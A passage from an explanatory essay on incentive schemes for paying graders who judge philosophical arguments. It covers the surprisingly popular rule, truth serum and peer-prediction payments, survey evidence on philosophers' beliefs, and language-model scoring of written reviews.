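The rule can also fail when the votes do carry some information. Suppose graders expect that 40% of them would catch a flaw if there were one, but only 8% catch this one. That is more than the 5% who would object to a sound argument, but it is below the average prediction of 11%, so the rule picks "sound". Even if everyone who found the flaw predicted that nobody would say "flawed", the average would fall only to 9%, still above 8%, because nearly all of the predictions come from graders who missed it.

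A shared error can also make the rule fail in the other direction. Suppose 15% of graders wrongly think that any argument that relies on a thought experiment is flawed. They know this view is unusual and predict 20% "flawed" verdicts, while everyone else predicts as before. On a sound argument that uses a thought experiment, 19% of the panel will say "flawed" and the average prediction will be 12%. The rule then overturns a correct majority, because a minority's shared error can make a verdict more common than predicted, just as better knowledge can.

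Prelec and colleagues claim only that their rule finds the best answer given the evidence people have. They note that this answer can be wrong when the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

### Capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art

Their tests covered 490 yes-or-no items. Three groups, 116 people in all, judged 50 statements about state capitals. Another 39 people on Mechanical Turk answered 80 general knowledge questions, and 25 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 images were benign or malignant. Twenty art professionals and 20 students without art training estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks.

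Across all the items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items where people were also asked for their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. In every study, including the one with dermatologists, it scored best on a measure of accuracy that corrects for chance agreement.

The gains varied a lot. The rule cut errors by 48% on questions about state capitals, but those questions suited it unusually well. Every statement named the state's largest city, so anyone who knew the right answer could also predict the mistake others would make.

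On general knowledge, the method cut errors by only 14%, even though the researchers had chosen questions so that the majority was wrong on about half of them in pilot tests. People had little idea how others would answer. The predicted split was between 40% and 60% for 81% of these questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. The method can correct a wrong majority only if some people know that the question is likely to mislead others. Graders of philosophy would likewise need to know which bad arguments are tempting.

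The art study is closer to the grading panel in one respect. People knew that expensive pieces are rare and guessed low when in doubt, just as graders who know that four arguments in five are sound will lean towards "sound". The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each voter had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the majority vote counted that knowledge again for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes for a high verdict.

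In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec says he thinks crowds often go wrong because some evidence is widely known and other evidence is known only to a small group. A majority vote favours the widely known evidence. He contrasts this with the usual picture of crowds, in which individual errors are random noise that averages out.

### Football, elections and basketball

Later researchers tried the rule on events that hadn't happened yet. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, recruited 100 people a week to predict the 256 games of an American football season. They applied the rule to those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", an average of 18 people a week, and reported 174 correct picks, compared with 172.5 from a majority vote of the same people (a tie counts as half). After another researcher, Marcellin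 Martinie, alerted them to mistakes caused by a coding error, they lowered the rule's total to 170, slightly below the majority vote, in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*.

The rule can be fragile in a group this small. In one game, only four of the 18 people (22%) picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the group had predicted that 20% would, so the rule chose the Browns. With one fewer vote for the Browns, it would have chosen the Steelers, who won.

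Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more tests and registered their plans in advance. They also quizzed people to find out who knew the subject. The last column shows forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, a website that uses statistical models.

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
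|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, top scorers on the quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, everyone | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same races, self-declared experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| The same races, top scorers on the quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

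Among forecasters who had shown their knowledge, the rule beat the other two ways of combining their picks every time. But it beat the majority vote by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games, and Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The rule did clearly worse among self-declared experts, so asking graders how good they are is a poor way for a company to pick its panel.

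Small studies can easily miss a real advantage. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal voters who were each right 75% of the time. A majority vote was right 86% of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule was almost never wrong with large samples. But a study with 30 people and 50 questions would have found a statistically significant difference between the two methods only about 40% of the time.

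Predicting games is also a poor stand-in for spotting flaws. Nobody knows the result before a game the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, so there is no well-informed minority for the rule to find. Spotting a clear logical error is more like the state capital question, since a reader who has found the error can often see why others would miss it.

### Giving more weight to people who expect disagreement

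Other methods use predictions to combine probabilities instead of votes. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) ask each person for a probability and a prediction of the group's average probability, then weight each person by the gap between the two. Someone with only common knowledge expects others to think as she does, so her gap is small and she gets little weight. They compare this with *minimal pivoting*, an earlier method by Palley and Soll, which takes the group's average probability and moves it further away from what the group predicted it would be.

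On the panel with persuasive flaws, a grader who saw a flaw reports 0.67 and expects an average of 0.29, a gap of 0.38. A grader who saw nothing reports 0.14 and expects an average of 0.19, a gap of 0.05. The first grader therefore gets about seven times the weight of the second.

| Combined probability that the argument is flawed | Flawed argument | Sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.35 | 0.16 |
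| Minimal pivoting | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Weighting by the gap | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Only weighting by the gap puts the flawed argument above one half, but it also makes the company more suspicious of sound arguments, because it gives extra weight to the few false alarms.

Martinie and colleagues tested the methods with 459 people on 500 true-or-false science statements from American school material. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect forecast, their method scored 6.6 points higher than the simple average and 4.2 points higher than minimal pivoting. Their version also pushed the final probabilities towards 0 or 1. When they did the same to the other two methods, its leads were 6.2 and 3.4 points. These gains are bigger than those in the sports studies, on questions that some participants could answer.

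*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines answers from several language models without using predictions. It estimates how the models' answers are correlated over many questions, which requires no answer key. The method consistently beat majority voting in the paper's tests.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

None of these studies asked people to find a mistake in an argument, and there seems to be no published test of the surprisingly popular rule on fallacies or philosophical reasoning. The closest work is *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018), which extended the rule to open questions and used a cognitive reflection test as a case study. These tests are made up of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

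*Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021) develops a related method and tests it on problems of this kind. In one, circle A rolls once around circle B, which has three times its radius, and participants had to say how many times A revolves. Of 217 people, mostly from top universities, 134 said three, because B's circumference is three times as long. Only 16 gave the correct answer, which is four because A makes an extra turn by going around B.

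Each person gave an answer and named one that other people might give. Kong, Li and colleagues assume that people who think further can foresee the mistakes of those who stop earlier, but not the reverse. For example, someone who has worked out "four" can remember being tempted by "three", but someone who stopped at "three" has no reason to think of "four". The method therefore looks for a ranking in which people mostly name answers ranked below their own. It counts how often people who gave each answer named each of the others, arranges the counts in a table, and chooses the order of answers that maximizes the sum of the squared counts above the diagonal.

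This put "four" at the top. On another question, the method picked a correct answer that only 3 people had given, while 74 had given the most popular answer. Across four sets of questions, on mathematics, the board game Go, general knowledge and the pronunciation of Chinese characters, its top answers were right much more often than the most popular ones.

This is encouraging for the company because the circle puzzle, like a persuasive flaw, uses plausible reasoning to lead most people to the same mistake. But these people solved a problem themselves and gave a short answer that others could check. A grader has to judge reasoning that somebody else has already laid out fluently, which may make the mistake harder to notice.

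### Contested moral questions

Anyone who wants a particular answer to win can cheat by predicting too few votes for it, so that its actual share looks surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people through the truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions. None of their own studies paid people this way. Participants got nothing, a flat fee, a donation to charity, entry in a prize draw or a bonus for accuracy.

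The economist Robin Hanson objects to such payments in *Surprising Popularity* on Overcoming Bias. He notes that an organiser could apply the method to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion and the existence of God, because nobody has to learn the truth later. But people who earn money by predicting each other's answers want to join the largest group that can coordinate on one answer. They will look for the truth only if that is the easiest way to coordinate. If a few people know from legal history that the official records name the wrong capital, they still do best by giving the answer in the records.

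Hanson suggests making coordination harder by questioning people separately, at random times and with unusual wording, or by giving them different parts of a problem. He isn't sure how well this would work. He expects the method to become popular anyway as a source of safe, standard answers, which he thinks people usually want more than true ones.

One reader replied that a wrong majority answer would get the most votes but wouldn't be surprisingly popular. That is a good defence of the rule when votes are honest, as in the worked example, but it doesn't answer Hanson's objection that the payments may stop people from voting honestly. If every grader writes "sound" and predicts that everyone else will too, no answer is surprisingly popular, so the rule can't choose between them. The company could avoid the problem by basing pay on something else, such as spot checks, and using the rule only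 to combine the graders' verdicts.

Another reader noted that the rule can fail even when people vote honestly. If people vote on whether homeopathy cures cancer, believers will know that they are a minority, but everyone else may not realise how many believers there are. If 10% vote yes and the average prediction for "yes" is 4%, the rule picks "yes" because it got more votes than predicted.

The problem is worse for moral questions, because nobody can check afterwards whether the surprising minority was right. The rule could favour a minority for good reason if its members notice a moral consideration that others overlook, and know that others overlook it, much like a grader who spots an equivocation. But the theorem requires more people to condemn a practice if it is wrong than if it isn't, and on a contested question the two sides disagree about that too.

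Without that condition, the result may depend only on how visible each side is. Suppose 45% of people say a practice is wrong, and they correctly predict that share. If the other 55% think only 35% condemn it, the average prediction is just under 40%, and the rule picks "wrong". If the same 45% campaign so loudly that the others think 55% condemn it, the average prediction rises above 50%, and the rule picks "not wrong", although nobody has changed their mind.

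## Do judgments of philosophical arguments meet the assumptions?

The payment rules depend on up to five assumptions: graders share a prior about how often arguments are flawed, the arguments in a batch look alike before anyone reads them, "flawed" means the same thing to everyone, graders err independently given the quality of the argument, and they care about the verdict only because it affects their pay. The invented panel meets all five by design, but real graders of philosophy would probably violate each of them to some extent.

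### Schools of thought

Philosophers usually call an argument sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so a sound argument must have a true conclusion. Someone who is 95% sure that God doesn't exist must therefore think, before reading an argument for God's existence, that it has at least a 95% chance of being unsound. A believer has no reason to start with that estimate. Graders who disagree about the conclusion therefore can't share a prior about the argument, unless the company asks a narrower question, such as whether the reasoning contains a mistake.

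Differences this large remove the panelists' incentive to read the argument. Suppose the atheist reads carefully and finds no flaw. Given the panel's error rates, she still thinks there is an 89% chance that the argument is flawed. When the rest of the panel uses the 20% base rate, the truth serum gives "flawed" the higher expected score for anyone who puts that chance above about 31%, so she reports "flawed" whatever she finds. A believer who starts at 2% and finds a flaw reaches only 11%, so she doesn't report it.

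Some rules assume less than a common prior. *Peer Truth Serum* uses a "self-predicting" condition. With two possible answers, it holds whenever seeing a flaw makes a grader think a peer is more likely to see one too. The atheist meets this condition, because finding a flaw raises her estimate from 57.5% to 59.6%. But the rule also divides the reward for each answer by that answer's published rate. If the company publishes a rate of 20% for "flawed" and she expects at least 55% of her peers to say "flawed" whatever she finds, she again does best by always saying "flawed".

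Philosophers do disagree this much. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports a survey of staff at 99 leading philosophy departments, 931 of whom answered 30 questions in late 2009. Among those who took a side on whether God exists, 21% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were atheists, compared with 87% of other respondents. Views on different questions are also correlated. Philosophers who believe in God are more likely to think that the mind isn't purely physical, and that free will exists but is incompatible with determinism. A grader's philosophical school therefore affects her expectations about arguments on many topics.

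Multi-task rules don't need a common prior, but schools of thought can distort their scores too. Suppose half of the arguments defend physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and half attack it. Suppose also that 67.6% of the graders who take a side are physicalists, as in the survey, and that everyone condemns the arguments against her own view without reading them. Graders from the same camp then always agree, graders from opposite camps never do, and verdicts on different arguments match half the time. A physicalist averages 0.676 × 0.5 − 0.324 × 0.5 = 0.18 points, more than twice what honest graders earn on the original panel. Her opponents lose 0.18 on average, and each would score highest by voting with the physicalists.

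The company can prevent this by comparing each argument only with others that defend the same conclusion. Raters who follow a party line give every argument in such a group the same verdict, so they earn nothing.

### What philosophers expect other philosophers to say

The truth serum also requires predictions, and philosophers are poor at predicting each other's answers. Alongside their survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a Metasurvey that asked people to estimate what percentage of the target philosophers would accept or lean towards each answer. This is close to the truth serum's second question, though respondents earned nothing for accurate predictions. Bourget and Chalmers say in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that they considered a prize but didn't want to encourage wild guesses.

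Predictions by the 216 respondents from the target departments were off by 14.79 percentage points on average. For a yes-or-no question, that is like expecting an even split when the true split is 35 to 65. Averaging the predictions didn't cancel out the errors. On four of the 30 questions, the average prediction had a less popular view in the lead, and on another 19 it underestimated the leading view's support.

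With the average predictions and actual shares, it is possible to estimate what some answers would have scored under the truth serum:

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Information score | Score for the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is an analytic–synthetic distinction | 50.0% | 70.6% | +0.35 | −0.53 |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% | −0.39 | +0.52 |
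| God doesn't exist | 76.0% | 83.3% | +0.09 | −0.36 |
| The mind is physical | 72.4% | 67.6% | −0.07 | +0.16 |

(The analytic–synthetic distinction separates statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those that depend on how the world is.)

These scores are only illustrative. The truth serum uses the geometric mean of the predictions, but the published figures are arithmetic means, which are never smaller, so the proper scores would be the same or higher. If half of the respondents had predicted 30% for the analytic–synthetic distinction and half 70%, its score would be +0.43. The people who made predictions also only partly overlapped with those who answered the survey. Bourget and Chalmers removed "other" answers, such as "the question is too unclear to answer", because respondents greatly underestimated how many people would give them. About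 a quarter of the answers on aesthetic value were "other".

In *Majoritarian Philosophy*, Hanson lists the surprisingly popular answer as one possible indicator of philosophical truth, alongside the most popular answer among professors and among specialists. These indicators can conflict. Most of the surveyed philosophers accept physicalism, but more of them reject it than they predicted, so rejection is the surprisingly popular answer. As with contested moral questions, a survey of opinions can't show whether that counts against physicalism. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that a view's popularity is evidence for it, and they suggest that what philosophers treat as received wisdom depends on what they think their colleagues believe.

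Errors of this size would matter on the grading panel. Suppose every grader predicts half the right share of "flawed" verdicts, so those who saw a flaw predict 20% instead of 40%, and the others predict 7.5% instead of 15%. If the panel's verdicts are honest, "flawed" then scores higher than "sound" both on a flawed argument (+1.49 against −0.75) and on a sound one (+0.19 against −0.01). Graders who see their scores would soon learn to write "flawed" every time. A multi-task rule avoids this problem because it doesn't use predictions.

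Seeing past results could improve the predictions. PhilPapers, the online philosophy index that runs the survey, planned no Metasurvey for its 2020 edition because the earlier results were already well known. The company could tell graders how often their colleagues call an argument "flawed", as long as those past verdicts were honest.

### Do philosophers overestimate their own side?

The truth serum assumes that people who hold a view give higher estimates of its popularity than people who reject it. The Metasurvey seems to contradict this, because respondents underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.52 percentage points on average and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.37.

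The comparison is misleading because most people hold majority views, and respondents underestimated support for most majority views. For example, 70.6% accept the analytic–synthetic distinction. If everyone predicted 50%, supporters would underestimate their own side by 20.6 points and opponents would overestimate theirs by the same amount. Because there are more supporters, people would underestimate their own side by 8.5 points on average, even though nobody's view affected their prediction.

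The same pattern can appear when people's views strongly affect their predictions, as the truth serum requires. Suppose supporters predict that 55% accept the distinction and opponents predict 38%. The overall average is still 50%. Supporters underestimate their side by 15.6 points and opponents overestimate theirs by 32.6. Across everyone, the average is an underestimate of 1.4 points, even though each side expects 17 points more support for its own view than the other side does.

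A fair test would compare how much support an answer's supporters and opponents predicted for it. The test might favour the truth serum, because Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers who held some of the most underestimated views, such as that a priori knowledge exists, tended to predict opinion more accurately. That would happen if holding a view led them to predict more support for it. But younger philosophers were also more accurate, so the accuracy of these predictions may have come from knowing current opinion better.

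### A collection of rated arguments

The Metasurvey asked about conclusions, whereas the company's graders would judge arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, come closer to that task. They collected short and long texts that defend a position, along with critiques of them, and had experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

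- centrality: how much the position depends on the claims under attack
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true
- clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing
- single issue: whether it sticks to one objection
- overall quality.

The paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions in areas such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. The project's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, gives a total of over 1,000 and says that rating a critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than 30. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests AI models on a later version with 763 critiques, all written by people. Even for short texts, the experts needed 5 to 15 minutes on average. If grading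 an argument took as long, the $2 that the panel's graders need for their effort would amount to $8 to $24 an hour.

Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques, without seeing each other's scores, to see how far they agreed. Two more people rated some of the critiques. The group then discussed the ratings for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a score only for a reason to do with the argument, not because others disagreed. The researchers measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences between scores on the criteria, with half the weight on overall quality.

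| Ratings compared with the group's final average | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| GPT-5, the best of the AI models in the paper | 0.17 |

The final average includes each rater's own scores, which makes the human figures look slightly better than they should. On a larger set of 209 critiques, the average difference between Oesterheld's ratings and Cooper's first ratings was 0.139.

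Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, which brought her from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI judges as she did this, but thought most of the improvement came from looking again. Much of the disagreement between careful experts may therefore come from slips that a second look can fix, which is encouraging for a company that wants to pay for careful judgments.

### Grades that mean different things

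The disagreements that remained after discussion were mostly about what the texts and grades meant. In one example, the position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether the position already accounted for this objection.

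Suppose these raters had to call the argument "flawed" or "sound" based on how damaging they found the critique. One of the four would say "flawed" if the cutoff were 0.5, and three would if it were 0.4. The company would learn little from either result about who had read carefully.

Raters can disagree about what a text means even when its author is present. One position in the collection is a blog post by Oesterheld himself, and the raters still debated what its main conclusion was. Experts also sometimes reject the options on the form. In the 2009 survey, 15.4% of specialists' answers rejected the choice between the main views, compared with 12.2% of non-specialists' answers. On the question of empiricism or rationalism, 38.8% of specialists' answers rejected the choice.

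A payment rule can by itself change what graders mean by "flawed". Under the multi-task rule, a grader does best by saying "flawed" whenever what she has read makes a peer more likely than usual to say it, regardless of her own standard. In a batch of excellent arguments, graders would therefore tend to mark the weakest as flawed. A detailed rubric helps by giving everyone the same standard, but the payment still rewards graders for applying whatever standard the others use.

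The collection also shows how hard it is to find similar items. Its critiques written by AI models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones by the researchers are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written a critique but could often tell. Under a multi-task rule, raters could be rewarded for guessing the source instead of weighing the objection. Comparing each critique only with others of the same position and from the same kind of source would reduce the problem, but many positions have only one rated critique or only bad ones.

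### Mistakes that good writing causes

Lehmann explains that honest reports should agree in peer prediction because the signals behind them have a common cause. If that cause is the quality of the argument, agreement is a reasonable proxy for accuracy. *Collective Revelation* states the usual assumption that people's beliefs come from independent random events whose distribution everybody knows. Persuasive writing adds a second common cause, which can lead many graders to the same wrong verdict. A payment rule based only on verdicts can't distinguish agreement due to quality from agreement due to persuasion.

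One argument in the collection claims to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone could accept it without accepting any moral claim. The moral content comes from the second premise, which implies that Bertie ought to do whatever she thinks he ought to do. A tempting but mistaken critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, an AI model, gave it 0.9 and called it insightful.

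*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, reports broader evidence from an AI judge. On one set of test items, an untrained model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of worthless AI-written critiques but only 10% of worthless human-written ones. Fluent or confident writing could explain the difference. But earlier AI judges had helped select the AI-written critiques, so an unusual number of them may fool such judges. Exact wording is unlikely to be the cause, because paraphrasing barely changed the model's scores. The study doesn't show that human graders, whom the company would be paying, share the weakness.

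If graders share a bias toward fluent writing, the multi-task rule pays them extra for it. Suppose half of the sound arguments and half of the flawed ones are fluently written. Graders catch 90% of flaws in the plain arguments but only 30% in the fluent ones, and they wrongly flag 15% of sound plain arguments and 5% of sound fluent ones. Their average error rates are the same as the original panel's, but they agree more often because they all respond to style in the same way.

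| Grader | Share of flaws caught | Points per argument against peers swayed by style |
|---|---|---|
| Swayed by style like the others | 60% | 0.120 |
| Ignores style, equally accurate | 60% | 0.080 |
| Ignores style, more accurate | 70% | 0.096 |

Both graders who ignore style wrongly flag 10% of sound arguments. The more accurate grader earns a fifth less than her colleagues, so a company that used pay to identify its best graders would pick the wrong people.

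Choosing graders who share a common prior can make shared error worse. The easiest way to find graders with similar expectations is to recruit them from one school of thought, but they are then also likely to overlook the same objections. A mixed panel has more varied blind spots, but its members' priors differ more. The company should probably still prefer a mixed panel, because it can limit the damage from different priors by sorting arguments by topic and conclusion, but no payment rule can recover an objection that nobody on the panel sees.

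High agreement among the collection's raters leaves the same doubt, because they worked together on the project. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

### Graders who care about the verdict

A philosopher who has defended a view for twenty years may not want a company to conclude that the best argument for it is flawed. In theory, pay can outweigh this preference, but how much a lie lowers her expected pay depends on whether she hides a flaw or invents one. Under the multi-task rule at $25 per point, a grader who saw a flaw expects to earn $5 by reporting it and to lose $5 by hiding it. A grader who saw no flaw expects to earn $1.25 by saying so and to lose $1.25 by inventing one.

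Protecting a bad argument for her own side therefore costs her $10, but condemning a good argument for the other side costs only $2.50. If getting the verdict she wants is worth between $2.50 and $10 to her, she will report the flaws she finds in arguments for her own side and invent flaws in arguments for the other. The company could give graders a mixture of arguments for and against each view and check whether their verdicts favour one side, but a grader who finds more flaws on one side may be right.

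The experts' views about the conclusion affected their ratings, but differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement. Cooper and colleagues found that people's intuitions, which often agree with their conclusions, affect how convincing they find an imagined case. One critique argues that poverty restricts freedom by comparing a person born without legs to one whose legs the government removes at birth. Four raters scored it between 0.35 and 0.78, and discussion didn't resolve their disagreement.

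### Judging a critique instead of a conclusion

The collection assumes that people can agree about the quality of an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues give the example of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most overall good. One objection is that it has trouble with infinite amounts of good. Supporters and opponents can both accept that this is a real problem, but that it barely matters when the author has limited the theory to finite cases.

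The ratings give the idea some support. In the test with 52 critiques, raters agreed closely on how strong a critique was even when they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. After discussion, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large.

Asking graders to judge a particular objection, rather than the whole argument, brings their expectations closer together, which matters for a payment rule. A convinced atheist may be almost certain that an argument for God's existence fails, but she can still be unsure whether a particular objection shows why. She also has less opportunity to help her side through her verdict on the objection, because good and bad positions both attract bad critiques.

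Critiques could also make persuasive flaws easier to judge. A grader who would miss a subtle shift in the meaning of a word may recognise it once someone points to the sentence. Suppose three critiques in ten succeed, roughly in line with the collection's average overall score of just over 0.3. If graders recognise 80% of successful critiques and wrongly accept 20% of the others, the multi-task rule gives honest graders 0.15 points per critique. It gives them 0.08 on the original panel and nothing on persuasive flaws that only one grader in ten catches.

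These error rates are invented. A fluent but mistaken critique can mislead graders, just as a fluent argument can. Vague critiques are also hard to grade. Cooper and colleagues found that AI models sometimes seem to make a correct point by accident, then show in the next sentence that they haven't understood it, and raters disagreed about how much credit that deserves. The researchers suggest using positions that need detailed critiques, because it is harder to read a sophisticated objection into a vague one.

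Asking about critiques also doesn't fully answer the company's original question, because when a critique fails, the argument may still have a flaw that the critique didn't mention. To call the argument sound, the company needs some reason to think that the critics would have found any serious flaw, and a persuasive writer can make such flaws hard to find.

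## Can written reasons be scored, and can language models help?

A company could pay its graders to write critiques instead of only answering "flawed" or "sound". Two graders who both say "flawed" may have found different problems, one real and one imaginary. If they have to name the problem, the company can tell the difference. If only one grader in ten notices a subtle flaw, the company can also show it to the other nine.

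Reasons also give a payment rule more information to use. Suppose each argument on the original panel has 20 sentences, and a real flaw is equally likely to be in any of them. Graders who catch a flaw name the right sentence, while those who raise a false alarm pick one at random. Before anyone reads the argument, a given grader has a 1% chance of objecting to sentence 7. Once one honest grader has objected to it, the chance that her peer does too rises to 36%, because two people rarely pick the same sentence by accident.

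Suppose the company pays each grader according to how much her report raises the log probability of her peer's report. This payment is the one from the original peer-prediction rule with logarithmic scoring, minus an amount she can't affect.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from honest reading | 0.028 | 0.22 |
| Pay per unit that covers $2 of effort | $72 | $9 |
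| Share of peers who must notice a flaw before reporting it pays | 26% | 8% |

The last row matters for a grader who is certain of a flaw but thinks only a tenth of her peers will notice it. When graders submitted only verdicts, she did better by hiding the flaw. If they must also identify the flawed sentence, she expects +0.10 for reporting it and +0.03 for hiding it, because matching the rare peer who names the same sentence adds so much to her score.

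Written reasons don't help when most graders make the same specific mistake. If most of them mistakenly object that the Aunt Dahlia argument's first premise already contains an "ought", they all get the large reward for matching.

To pay this way, the organiser needs a forecast of the peer's report for every report a grader might make. The organiser could list these forecasts for 20 sentences, but not for free text.

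### Predicting one review from another

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, get the forecasts from a language model. Such a model works by estimating how likely each possible next word is, so it can also estimate how likely a second review is, given the first. For the grading panel, the procedure would be:

1. The company gives the model the first grader's review and a prompt to act as the second reviewer of the same argument.
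2. It doesn't let the model write freely. It feeds in the second grader's actual review and records the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it.
3. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities to get the log probability of the whole review.
4. It does the same without the first review. The difference is the first grader's score.

Lu and colleagues' basic rule pays the sum in step 3, which gives the first grader the same incentives.

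Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so Lu and colleagues also offer a cruder version. It uses a model to break the second review into separate judgments and rate, from −3 to 3, how strongly the first review supports or contradicts each one, then adds up the ratings to get the score.

They prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's forecasts are close enough to the true probabilities. The most a reviewer could gain by deviating is the size of the forecasting error multiplied by the pay per unit. At $9 per unit, an error of 0.05 would let a reviewer gain up to 45 cents by lying. The possible gain is larger for hard tasks, because the company has to raise the pay per unit to cover the extra effort.

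One review can also help predict another just because both reviewers write in the same style or summarise the paper before judging it. The rule would then reward phrasing and summary, which a chatbot can supply in seconds. To reduce this, Lu and colleagues first have a model rewrite every review in a standard format and remove the summary. They also try adding the paper's abstract to the prompt, so that a review that only repeats the abstract does little to improve the forecast. A company could likewise add the argument being judged and the stock objections that chatbots raise to the prompt, much as Zhang and colleagues adjust for copied verdicts.

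### How well the scores track quality

Lu and colleagues tested the rule on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference, and on about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They deleted every other sentence or judgment from reviews, or replaced whole reviews with reviews of something else, and average scores fell every time. When they swapped in irrelevant reviews, the change was also clearer in text scores than in scores based only on numerical ratings.

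They then replaced human reviews of the papers with reviews written by two OpenAI models. The percentages below are estimated from the average and spread of the differences, whose distribution was roughly bell-shaped.

| Human review replaced with one by | Average fall in score | Chance the human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no abstract in the prompt | 10.0 | 70% |
| GPT-4, no abstract in the prompt | 2.9 | 56% |
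| GPT-3.5, abstract in the prompt | 9.2 | 74% |
| GPT-4, abstract in the prompt | 5.4 | 64% |

The ranking matched the researchers' expectations, and adding the abstract helped against GPT-4. But one score is weak evidence of a review's quality, so a company would have to average scores over many arguments to tell a careful grader from one who pastes in a chatbot's text. The researchers also assumed that the human reviews were better, and they used models from 2023. If a newer model's reviews predict a careful human's review just as well, the rule would not pay the human more on average.

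Nobody in these tests was trying to cheat, but graders could raise their scores a lot by coordinating what they write. Suppose a review has 200 tokens, and the scoring model gives each an average probability of about one in ten. Two graders who agree to submit the same review could gain up to 460 units. The difference between human and machine-written reviews is 3 to 10 units. The company could reject identical texts, but graders could still agree to raise the same objections in different words.

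### Scoring a review against an expert's

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, avoid the problem of coordination by comparing each review with one from an expert. Their setting is a university course in which students review each other's homework and the instructor reviews the same homework. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads all the instructor's reviews for one homework problem and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
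2. It marks which of these points each instructor review agrees or disagrees with, which shows how common each mistake is.
3. It does the same for the student's review, leaving a point blank if the student doesn't mention it.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's marks with the instructor's.

The rule gives a higher score for noticing something unusual. If one submission in five contains a certain mistake, a student scores 1 for correctly pointing it out, 0.625 for correctly saying it is absent and 0.5 for not mentioning it.

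Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is the best strategy if the language model reads every review correctly and each student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing about it. They also prove that, even with an unreliable model, a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't score higher on average than by saying "I don't know", however she words her review. She can't tell which of the instructor's reviews hers will be compared with, so no text she writes can do better than the base rates.

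Some points, such as whether a submission is long, are too easy to be worth rewarding. Wu and Hartline therefore group the points by topic and score only the two topics with the most points, assuming that an instructor has more to say about important topics. That assumption seems less safe for philosophy, where the decisive objection may be a single sentence about one word.

On 628 reviews from three courses, the scores ranked students much as the instructor's marks for those reviews did, and they matched the students' overall course grades better than the marks did. The scores were also harder to manipulate than ChatGPT's direct comparison of the two reviews.

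The grading company can use this to get more out of spot checks. An expert's written explanation of why an argument fails gives the company something much more specific than a verdict to compare graders' reasons with. As with any spot check, though, a grader gets no reward for finding a flaw that the expert missed.

### Metrics that resist manipulation

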